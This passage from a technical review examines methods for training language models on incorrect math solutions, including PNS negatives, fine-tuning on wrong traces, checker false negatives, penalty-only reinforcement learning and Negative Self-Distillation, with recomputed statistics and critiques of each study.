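or about 3 points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference has to be nearly twice its standard error, or about 5.9 points here, so a gain of 3.67 doesn't qualify. Unlimited attempts would lower the threshold only to about 5 points.

The same calculation for all seven tests gives a standard error of about 1 point for the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's two means, and the actual difference is 0.52 points. All three solvers improved, which is mildly encouraging, but that would happen one time in eight if each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

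These estimates still leave out random variation between training runs. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a method related to DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with five random seeds. The model's AIME 2024 score averaged 9.3% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and its mean over eight mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If PNS training varies as much, two runs of the same method would often differ by more than the half point that PNS added. The comparison is rough because the model was smaller and some of the tests were different, but it shows why one training run per method isn't enough to detect an effect of this size.

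These tests can mislead for reasons besides noise. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a different training method, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that some models have already seen AIME 2024 problems and can complete half of the problem statements from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from PNS was indeed smaller on AIME 2025, at 1.34 points, or four attempts out of 300. They also note that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not Llama models, and recommend repeating experiments outside the Qwen family. Di and colleagues did so, and the Llama solver improved the least.

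The ablations show that the choice of training signal mattered for Qwen2.5-7B. Without the wrong-answer condition, its mathematics score fell by more than six points, several times the likely error. Removing the reward model or the rounding from the full reward changed the score by only about two points, so those effects are much less certain.

### Comparison with other negatives

Di and colleagues also tried three other ways of using wrong solutions after reinforcement learning. One was to fine-tune the solver on wrong solutions directly. The others used DPO, with rejected texts that were either ordinary failures or the work of a generator trained on a judge's ratings of quality. These are the means over the seven tests, again recomputed:

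| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| DPO, ordinary failures | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| DPO, judge-trained generator | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| DPO, PNS | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

None of the alternatives beat reinforcement learning alone on average for any solver. This finding is arguably more useful than the gain from PNS, because several of the losses are larger than that gain. Training an already well-trained model on wrong solutions without much care is more likely to harm it than help it.

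Di and colleagues argue that ordinary failures are too easy to tell from correct solutions. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they had DeepSeek-V3 rate 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. It rated the errors as obvious in 3,018 pairs, and only 59 of the incorrect solutions, about 1.4%, as so deceptive that rejecting them took deep analysis. Someone who wants thousands of convincing errors will probably have to search a much larger set of failures or create the errors deliberately.

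But obvious errors should only be a weak training signal, which doesn't explain why DPO with ordinary failures lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by more than four points. Much of that drop came from GPQA-Diamond, where the solver fell from 32.32% to 21.21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The Llama solver also fell to 21.21%. Scores that low suggest that the training disrupted something more basic than scientific reasoning, such as how reliably the model states its choice.

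Leaving out a single test, GPQA-Diamond, also reverses the ranking for the Llama solver. DPO with ordinary failures then has a mean of 28.48, ahead of PNS (27.81) and reinforcement learning alone (27.57). This is because ordinary failures raised the solver's ARC score from 69.80% to 78.50%, a much larger gain than PNS produced for any solver. The judge-trained generator lowered the same score to 59.30%. The model trained only on mathematics, so its knowledge of grade-school science is unlikely to have changed that much.

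PNS solutions are more plausible than ordinary failures, but they also come from a different model, so a solver could learn to avoid that model's style. Style can't fully explain any benefit, because the generator trained without the wrong-answer condition was also a separate model, and its solutions did harm. A cleaner test would compare wrong solutions from the PNS generator that the reward model rated highly with ones that it rated poorly.

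Wu and colleagues made ordinary failures more useful by changing which pairs the solver trains on as it improves. In their analysis, a pair's value is roughly (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the current model assigns to the correct ordering of the two solutions. A pair that the model confidently gets wrong, at p = 0.1, has a value of 9, while one at p = 0.5 has a value of 1 and one at p = 0.9 about 0.1. Over five training runs, selecting pairs by a version of this score gave the model a mean of 37.3%, compared with 36.1% when it trained on all the pairs.

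The ranking of the pairs also changed so much during training that the rank correlation between early and late checkpoints fell below 0.5. This is a problem for a fixed set of negatives, however convincing. PNS solutions are chosen to fool a fixed reward model, while the errors the solver can still learn from depend on what it has already learned. Wu and colleagues also began with mostly obvious errors and gradually added harder ones, whereas Di and colleagues aimed for convincing errors from the start.

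One practical advantage is that a single generator served all three solvers. But building it required training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, and it supplied only the rejected half of the DPO pairs. RISE needs no separate generator, and it gained at least as much in most of its comparisons with ordinary pairs.

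## Fine-tuning on wrong solutions as if they were right

RISE, PNS and per-step DPO all train models to avoid negative examples. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models to reproduce traces with incorrect final answers, without marking the answers as incorrect. These models did about as well on mathematics as models trained on traces with correct answers, and much better on other subjects.

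A solver can learn something from a wrong trace because most of the trace may be sound. One of their examples asks for a car's average speed from a distance-time graph. The labels 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 sit on every second gridline, so the gridlines are 20 miles apart. The trace takes them to be 40 miles apart and gets 320 miles in five hours, or 64 miles per hour instead of 32. But apart from the scale, it reads the points correctly, treats the distances as cumulative, divides by the right time and checks the total by adding up the hourly distances. SFT reinforces these steps along with the misreading.

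### Right and wrong traces from one teacher

Qwen3-8B wrote all the traces, answering questions from OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. Tian and colleagues sorted the traces by final answer, discarded those longer than 8,192 tokens and kept equal numbers of positives and negatives, about 7,200 traces in total for mathematics and 17,400 for MMLU. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

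These are the results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B trained on the mathematics traces. The mathematics column is the mean of four tests.

| Training traces | Mathematics | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ACPBench | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95 | 55.80 | 26.56 | 51.10 | 28.77 | 57.29 |
| Positives | 53.51 | 61.03 | 32.70 | 60.58 | 33.38 | 68.60 |
| Negatives | 53.48 | 73.11 | 53.74 | 71.73 | 38.98 | 71.81 |
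| Both | 52.66 | 72.24 | 53.71 | 70.84 | 38.27 | 72.06 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, BBH is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, ACPBench tests planning, and HeadQA contains questions from healthcare exams. All five models did better on MMLU and these four tests after training on negatives. Average scores were 12 points higher with negatives than with positives on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, and 4 points higher on ACPBench and HeadQA.

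The effect was much smaller in the other direction. Models trained on negative MMLU traces scored only 2 points higher on mathematics than those trained on positive ones. One of the four mathematics tests has just 40 problems, which the models attempted once each, so a few lucky answers could move the average. Without that test, every model still scored higher after training on negatives, by 1.8 points on average, so the small effect is probably real. However, training on negatives left the four Qwen models 2.3 to 5.0 points lower on the in-domain tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH) than training on positives did.

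### Variety, slow fitting and hesitation

Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of errors in the negatives. They argue that correct solutions tend to follow a few templates, while wrong ones fail in many ways. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each negative to one of nine types of error, which they divide into 22 recurring patterns (their labeling prompt lists 25). They then draw on invariant risk minimization, a theory that a model that must do well in several environments should come to rely on features that work in all of them. They treat each type of error as an environment and suggest that a model trained on negatives learns reasoning habits that hold up across subjects.

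They support this account with two observations. The training loss fell more slowly on negatives, whereas on positives it dropped abruptly around the start of each new epoch, which they take as a sign of overfitting. The models trained on negatives were also less certain about what to write next. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v coming next and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is zero when the model is sure of the next token. During reasoning, entropy was 36% higher on average after training on negatives than after training on positives. The model also wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often and used fewer numerals, which Tian and colleagues interpret as exploring more paths before committing to an answer.

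Neither observation shows that errors caused the gain. A model would also fit the negatives more slowly if their questions were harder or their traces longer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) supports the view that fast fitting can be a bad sign, since traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave a lower training loss than traces from gpt-oss-120b but worse results on reasoning tests. However, removing the DeepSeek traces that branched most often improved the results by 3.6 points on average, which fits poorly with the idea that more exploration in the training traces helps.

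### Giving more weight to slow learners

Training on both kinds of trace kept nearly all of the gain outside mathematics. Tian and colleagues tried to get more out of this mixture with a method called Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW), which emphasizes the traces on which the model is making the least progress. If ℓ is the loss on a trace, its progress is Δ = ℓ(previous epoch) − ℓ(current epoch), and its weight is

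w = α · (1 − σ(βΔ))

Every weight is 1 in the first epoch. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, while one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23. GLOW's weights don't depend on whether a trace is labeled correct or incorrect, but in a run with Qwen2.5-3B, negatives made up 75% to 80% of the most heavily weighted traces early in training.

The formula is based on the idea that a trace's loss falls quickly when its gradient points the same way as the overall update. A small drop therefore suggests that training is neglecting what the model could learn from that trace. Tian and colleagues also derive a generalization guarantee, but it assumes that the upweighted traces cover the neglected directions, which is the main thing in doubt. A trace may also be slow to learn because it is incoherent, and GLOW would still give it extra weight.

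GLOW's gains were modest but unusually consistent. It beat the unweighted mixture for all five models, with both training sets, in every group of tests. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, it raised the mean score from 52.66% to 55.18% on mathematics and from 65.60% to 67.25% on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH. Training on positives alone gave 51.44% on those three tests, so adding the negatives helped far more there than weighting them did.

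GLOW also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. After the same GRPO training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.47% on MMLU when it started from GLOW and 72.82% when it started from ordinary fine-tuning. The order of the two stages may matter, since Di and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning made solvers worse.

### Most of the mathematical errors may not be errors

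Gemini's labels raise a more basic problem. This is how it sorted the negatives:

| Type of error | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation system | 2,599 (71%) | 2,024 (23%) |
| Logical | 195 (5%) | 4,116 (47%) |
| Understanding | 435 (12%) | 1,056 (12%) |
| Special cases, such as hallucination | 301 (8%) | 1,137 (13%) |
| Calculation, completeness, formal, knowledge and programming | 130 (4%) | 364 (4%) |
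| Total | 3,660 | 8,697 |

The labeling prompt divides "Evaluation System Errors" into "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the reference answer is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the checker failed to recognize a right answer. Neither is a mistake in the trace, so if Gemini's labels are correct, about 71% of the mathematical negatives are false negatives, and only 1,061 traces contain a mistake. Tian and colleagues cite these counts as evidence that the errors are diverse, but by far the largest category consists of errors in the evaluation rather than in the reasoning.

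Gemini may have overused the category. It had to pick a single label after seeing both the reference answer and the trace, and a confident trace could have led it to label the reference as wrong. Tian and colleagues don't report checking the labels by hand. But even if Gemini mislabeled a third of these cases, nearly half of the mathematical negatives would still be correct solutions.

This would explain why negatives and positives tied on mathematics, since both sets would be mostly correct solutions. It also fits the difference between the two training sets. The mathematics negatives, which had the higher share of false negatives, beat positives by a wide margin outside their own domain. The MMLU negatives, which contained more real errors, had a much smaller advantage outside their domain and did worse within it. Two training sets can't establish a trend, and these two also differ in subject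 and format.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt transfer to other domains, while long traces with verified answers helped. This conflicts with Tian and colleagues' result only if the negatives in that study really are low-quality solutions, so false negatives would also make the two findings easier to reconcile.

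### How often checkers reject correct answers

Other researchers have also found many correct solutions among supposed failures. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a distilled DeepSeek model write four solutions to each of over 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the solutions that gave a final answer in the required box. Two other language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were mistakes. The researchers read 200 of these cases and disagreed with the models' verdict in only one.

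The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Differences in units are another cause. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a rule-based checker may treat as different answers.

The true share was probably higher than 38.5%. Requiring two models to agree excludes correct answers that either one missed, and the manual check covered only answers both had accepted. The models judged answers against the reference, so they could easily miss wrong references, although they found three. Finding more would require solving the problems again, for example by having several strong models answer them and looking for cases where the models agree with each other but not with the reference.

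Other estimates are lower. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, mentions a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct. It also reports that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average. That rate may seem too high to produce a set of negatives in which 71% of the solutions are correct.

The share of false negatives depends on the solver's accuracy as well as the checker's. Suppose a checker recognizes 90% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a solver gets 50 of 100 problems right, the checker rejects 5 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 9% of the negatives are false. If the solver gets 90 right, the checker rejects 9 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so 47% are false. A stronger teacher therefore produces a more contaminated set of negatives. The 8,192-token limit probably increased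 the contamination, because models tend to write their longest traces on the problems they fail.

### Why the negatives could still win

False negatives can explain a tie, but not why the negatives did so much better outside mathematics. They may have taught the models to answer in more varied formats. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.49% on MMLU but only 0.47% on MMLU-Pro and 2.30% on HeadQA, far below what guessing would give. Scores that low must mostly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. After training on a few thousand mathematics traces, which can't have taught it much medicine, the same model scored 47.81% on HeadQA with positives and 65.17% with negatives.

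Every positive ends in an answer that the checker could match. If the negatives include many correct answers that it couldn't match, they would cover a wider range of ways to end a solution. A solver trained only on the positives might work out the right value on MMLU-Pro but give that value instead of the option's letter. Xu, Li and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where training on questions with easily checked answers led to poor results on questions whose answers are hard to check.

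The entropy measurements are compatible with this explanation. On questions outside mathematics, the model trained on positives had higher entropy while writing its final answer (0.757) than while reasoning (0.669), whereas the model trained on negatives had lower entropy while writing its answer (0.783) than while reasoning (0.917). Tian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a collapse caused by overfitting, but one would also expect it from a model that doesn't know what form its answer should take. The mixture's results also fit, because adding an equal number of positives to the negatives lowered the MMLU score by only about a point. If a model only needs to see some other kinds of ending, not every trace has to supply one. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone counts the unreadable answers.

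Training on positives also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66.49% to 41.95%, whereas training on negatives lowered it only to 62.14%. Negatives had the advantage on this test because they did less harm, but this can't be the general explanation, since the Qwen models improved on MMLU after either kind of training.

Ren and colleagues warn that scores outside the training domain can fall before they recover, which makes short training runs misleading. Tian and colleagues showed that they had not stopped training on positives too soon. Between 5 and 20 epochs, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score barely changed with positives (60.95% to 61.03%), while with negatives it rose from 62.58% to 73.11%. Tian and colleagues also repeated the experiment with five models and in both directions, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap.

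They don't report matching the two sets by question or trace length, though. The questions a teacher fails are usually harder than those it solves, and the token limit caps the traces without making the two sets equally long. A better test would divide the negatives by Gemini's label, train one model on the 2,599 apparent false negatives and another on traces with real errors, and compare each with a model trained on correct traces for the same questions.

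### Training on errors that are certainly errors

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, came closer to such a test. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT and, where they could, picked one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer to the same problem. On GSM8K, the two kinds of solution were about equally useful. Gemma-2-2B reached 40% after training on the incorrect solutions, 38% after training on the correct ones, and 29% after training on solutions written by people. On MATH, however, the correct solutions did better, with 23% against 19% for the incorrect ones.

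Their clearest evidence comes from the number game Countdown. A program can check whether an answer hits the target by doing the arithmetic, so there is no reference answer to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues also kept only wrong traces whose answers followed the rules of the game, which means that each one really did miss the target. Here correct traces were far better:

| Model | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
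|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

The models still learned something from the wrong traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9% with four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, half its score after training on wrong traces. All these scores are each model's best at any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated, and all the tests were in-domain. The results therefore don't rule out an advantage for real errors on other subjects, but they show that correctness can matter a great deal once false negatives are removed.

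The severity of a trace's errors also matters. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems, while four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. They then asked Gemma for completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct traces. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the training set, 14% at half and 12% at three quarters. Trained on flawed traces alone, it scored 8%, below the 12% it scored before any fine-tuning.

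## Pushing a model away from its own careless reasoning

Reinforcement learning penalizes wrong solutions, unlike fine-tuning on them. But it usually rewards correct solutions at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the penalties contribute. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training one copy of a solver only with rewards for its correct solutions and another only with penalties for its incorrect ones. The penalty-only copy did nearly as well as a solver trained with both.

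### Penalties without rewards

The solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH. Correct solutions earned +1 and incorrect ones −1. For the tests, Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem and estimated how often at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. The table gives the percentages for one attempt, which is ordinary accuracy, and for 256 attempts, which is the share of problems solved at least once.

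| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The three trained solvers score similarly when they get one attempt at each problem. With 256 attempts at each MATH problem, the solver trained only with rewards did worse than it had before training, while the one trained only with penalties did no worse. Rewards make a solver more likely to repeat solutions it has already found and less likely to try others that might also work. The AIME results for 256 attempts differ by at most three problems, so they add little evidence.

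Zhu and colleagues explained where the probability goes by working out how a penalty changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If the model gives probability p to a token in a wrong solution, the penalty lowers that token's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises every other token's score in proportion to p times that other token's own probability.

Suppose a solver has correctly reduced the $40 price to $30 and is about to write how much the 25% rise adds. It gives "$10" a probability of 0.5, "$7.50" 0.4 and "$8" 0.1. It writes "$10" and gets the problem wrong. The training update lowers the score of "$10" by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and raises the score of "$7.50" by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and that of "$8" by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability of "$10" then falls to about 40% and that of "$7.50" rises to about 50%. "$7.50" gains the most because it already had the second-highest probability,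 since the training signal doesn't indicate which answer is right.

Penalties should therefore help only when a solver's other likely choices include good ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this on problems less familiar to the model. On MATH500, penalties alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% it reached with both rewards and penalties. On SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, penalties alone left it at its starting score of 1.5%, while rewards alone raised it to 24.8% and both together to 42.6%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.8% to zero on the same puzzles with penalties alone, and reached 21.0% with both.

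### Why ordinary language is at risk

Penalizing a whole failed solution also penalizes its commas, words like "the" and "so", and any correct arithmetic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, correct solutions contain many of the same tokens, so rewarding those solutions offsets much of the penalty on them. *TTPO* (2026) points out that training on negatives alone removes this offset. Its method penalizes only half of the tokens in each failed solution, chosen mainly for their low probability under the model.

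In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, common words are fairly safe because a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the push on "$10". But the analysis treats each position in the text separately, so it leaves out likelihood displacement, in which training against a wrong solution can lower the probability of a similar correct one.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave small models a single GRPO update on one problem at a time. Some correct solutions barely gained probability or even lost it, especially when the wrong solutions to the same problem were nearly right. Removing the penalties on wrong solutions usually let the correct ones gain much more. The penalties were still useful, even though some of them fell on the wrong tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter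 model trained without any penalties scored 1.3 points lower on average than it did with ordinary GRPO.

Longer training can do more serious harm. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that penalties alone eventually made Qwen3-8B-Base write garbled text. Zhu and colleagues also saw accuracy decline after hundreds of updates. They avoided this by adding the rewards back at a tenth of their usual weight, which also raised the solver's single-attempt score on MATH to 76.6%.

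### Using bad instructions to choose the tokens

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the 2025 study, presents a method (NSD) meant to penalize only the tokens that reflect careless reasoning. NSD reverses an existing technique in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the correct solution.

That copy is given the answer, so it has little need to hesitate or check. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training a solver to imitate the copy can suppress the solver's expressions of uncertainty. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) traces the problem to a training signal that favours tokens the solution already implies over tokens used in deliberation.

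In NSD, the solver instead moves away from a copy of itself that has instructions to reason badly. The solver first writes a solution to a training problem, then uses the problem and solution to write an instruction that begins "You are a student who…". The instruction must describe a bad habit, recommend a tempting shortcut and forbid the check that would catch the mistake, without using any numbers from the problem. For the price problem, it might describe a student who cancels equal percentage changes and never checks what each one applies to.

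Two frozen copies of the original model then read the solver's solution without writing anything themselves. One sees only the problem, and the other also sees the bad instruction. For each token in the solution, the first copy gives a probability p_ref and the second gives p_neg. The gate is

G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

A token gets a positive gate if the instruction makes it more likely. Otherwise, the gate is zero and the token isn't penalized. Calculating the gate takes much less compute than estimating each step's value from repeated completions, and it doesn't require an answer key. But because NSD never checks the final answer, it can also penalize tokens in correct solutions.

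### A bounded penalty

The penalty is based on unlikelihood training, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which shrinks as p falls. Welleck and colleagues applied it to words that had already appeared in the text, while still training the model on the correct next word.

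This loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. Pei and colleagues therefore pass it through the sigmoid function, which simplifies to

σ(−log(1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p)

The penalty on a token is G/(2 − p), where p is the token's probability under the solver being trained. If p_ref is 0.2, p_neg is 0.5 and p is 0.3, the gate G is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the penalty is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18.

Pei and colleagues say the bound prevents exploding gradients, but their own derivation describes a milder problem. With the ordinary unlikelihood loss, the push on a token's score is G × p, which never exceeds the gate. The trouble is that it is strongest for the tokens the solver is surest of, such as punctuation. With the bounded penalty, the push is

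G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

which peaks at p = 2/3 and fades to zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, it is about a hundredth of the ordinary push. The p(1 − p) factor is the same one that protects common words in the 2025 analysis, so the main new element in NSD is the gate.

The full loss for a token adds an anchoring term that discourages the solver from drifting away from the original model:

L = G / (2 − p) + α · p_ref · log(p_ref / p)

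Pei and colleagues set α to 0.01. At that setting, the anchor pushes the probability of the token in the example up about a sixteenth as hard as the penalty pushes it down. Even so, training without the anchor collapsed at around the 120th update. They report no accuracy figures for solvers trained without the gate or with the ordinary unlikelihood loss, so it isn't clear how much either choice contributes.

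### Gains with thinking turned off and on

Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on MATH problems, without using the answers. In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model reasons at length before answering. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty thinking block, and the model goes straight to its solution. Training and the main tests used non-thinking mode. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over seven mathematics tests, with eight attempts per problem.

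| Model | Before training | After NSD | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7 | 28.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 to 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.2 | 44.7 | 7.5 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 44.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 to 7.9 |

The largest gains were on competition problems. The 4B model rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 17.9% to 29.2% on AIME 2026, but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH500. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 8.3 points on average, so NSD did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

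Three other methods gained at most 1.9 points with any of the models. One was On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the solver imitates a copy that sees the correct solution. This may not have been a fair test of OPSD, because the copy ran in non-thinking mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that OPSD's gains come mostly from running the copy in thinking mode, and that the correct solution barely changes the copy's probabilities. Pei and colleagues also didn't compare NSD with the penalty-only training from 2025, which is the obvious test of whether targeting the penalties helps.

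With thinking turned on, the benefit was much smaller. Pei and colleagues tested only the 4B model this way, choosing the checkpoint that did best in thinking mode, and its mean accuracy across seven tests rose by 3.0 points. Most of this gain came from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 45.9% to 57.9%. The average gain on the other six tests was 1.5 points.

The OlympiadBench result is also odd because, before training, the 4B model scored slightly lower with thinking on (45.9%) than with it off (47.8%), although thinking raised its AIME 2024 score from 23.8% to 75.8%. With thinking on, it also scored only 79.8% on MATH500, while Zhu and colleagues measured 94.5% for the same model on the full MATH test set. The checker may have rejected many correct answers. If so, part of the 12-point jump could come from a change in how the solver writes its answers.

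### Irrelevant text works about as well

NSD's instructions are meant to target the errors a solver is likely to make on a particular problem. Pei and colleagues tested simpler versions on the 4B model, using four of the seven tests. Instructions based on the problem alone, without the solver's solution, gave an average gain of 7.3 points, compared with 7.8 for the standard method. Even a random Wikipedia passage, presented as possibly useful context, was competitive.

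The passages did better still when Pei and colleagues used the NSD loss as a negative reward in reinforcement learning. These are the average gains in percentage points over the same four tests:

| Added text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction based on the solver's current solution | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Random Wikipedia passage | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

A passage about an unrelated subject can't target a misconception about percentages. Pei and colleagues suggest that such a passage works because distraction makes the model reason worse in general. That may be right, but it leaves little evidence that tailored instructions matter. Pei and colleagues also didn't test an instruction to reason well. If penalizing the tokens that this instruction makes more likely helped just as much, the gains would have little to do with careless reasoning.

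The gate also seems unlikely to pick out reasoning errors. Pei and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical ones, such as digits and operators, and "style" tokens, such as punctuation, connectives and words like "the". On average, the gate was 2.6 to 3.5 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical ones. They present this as an improvement on OPSD, whose ratio was 5.4, but the strongest penalties still tend to fall on wording. These penalties may still affect reasoning, because a word such as "so" can mark a hasty conclusion. They are more likely to change how a solver works through a problem than to correct its arithmetic.

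### Do longer answers explain the gain?

NSD training did make the solver's answers more reflective. Across three competition tests, the 4B model's use of expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer, while OPSD reduced it to 2.2. On one problem about an 11-sided polygon with a perimeter of 20, the untrained model guessed that the figure was symmetric and failed in all eight attempts. The NSD-trained solver tested several guesses, wrote that its approach might not be working, and found an equation that gave the right answer. It succeeded in four of eight attempts.

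Training a model without these expressions can lower its accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on its own correct solutions, written without any expressions of doubt. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. But extra reflection can't account for all of NSD's gain. On AIME 2024, where the 4B model improved by 12 points, its count of reflective expressions rose only from 6.8 to 6.9. On HMMT, the count rose from 1.7 to 8.1, while accuracy improved by 5.5 points.

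Counts per answer also rise when answers get longer, and Pei and colleagues don't report answer lengths. There is good reason to suspect the answers did get longer. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone lengthened a solver's answers, while rewards alone shortened them. NSD's bad instructions also tell the model to take shortcuts and skip checks, so a solver trained away from them should write more.

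Length matters here because Qwen3 already has another way to reason, its thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in non-thinking mode. On 90 AIME problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its reflective expressions increased tenfold. Without GRPO, the same model scored 74% in thinking mode.

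They then tested whether the training taught the model something new or partly switched its thinking mode back on. When they multiplied the weight changes from training by up to three, accuracy in non-thinking mode rose as high as 72% but never passed 74%. The model also began to write the marker that ends a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. In another experiment, they identified a small part of the 8B model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. Resetting that part to its original values while the trained model wrote its answers removed 75% of the improvement.

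Zhu, Liu and colleagues didn't test NSD, but its results fit the same explanation. Its gains were large with thinking off and small with it on, and the solver's answers showed more hesitation. The results of the 2025 penalty-only training fit too. In non-thinking mode, it brought Qwen3-4B to 94.0% on MATH, just short of the 94.5% the model had reached beforehand with thinking on. Training with rewards alone brought no improvement. A stronger test of NSD would compare solvers at equal answer lengths and repeat the experiment on internal activity.

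Even if NSD only reactivates the thinking mode, it still makes the non-thinking mode more accurate. But for anyone who can accept longer answers, turning thinking on is easier and raises the untrained 4B model's mean from 37.2% to 68.8%, about four times the gain from NSD.

All seven tests were in mathematics, and Pei and colleagues trained only Qwen3 models. They also didn't test reworded problems or problems with misleading additions. Since penalties alone failed on SynLogic, NSD may not help with unfamiliar kinds of problems, where a solver that abandons its first idea may not have a better one.

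## Training models to find hidden errors

Critics are models that look for errors in a solution. Researchers test them on planted errors and on errors that models made by accident. Some also train critics against a second model whose task is to hide its mistakes. These methods can produce better critics, but it is harder to show that training a model to find errors also makes it better at solving problems.

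### Planted errors and natural ones

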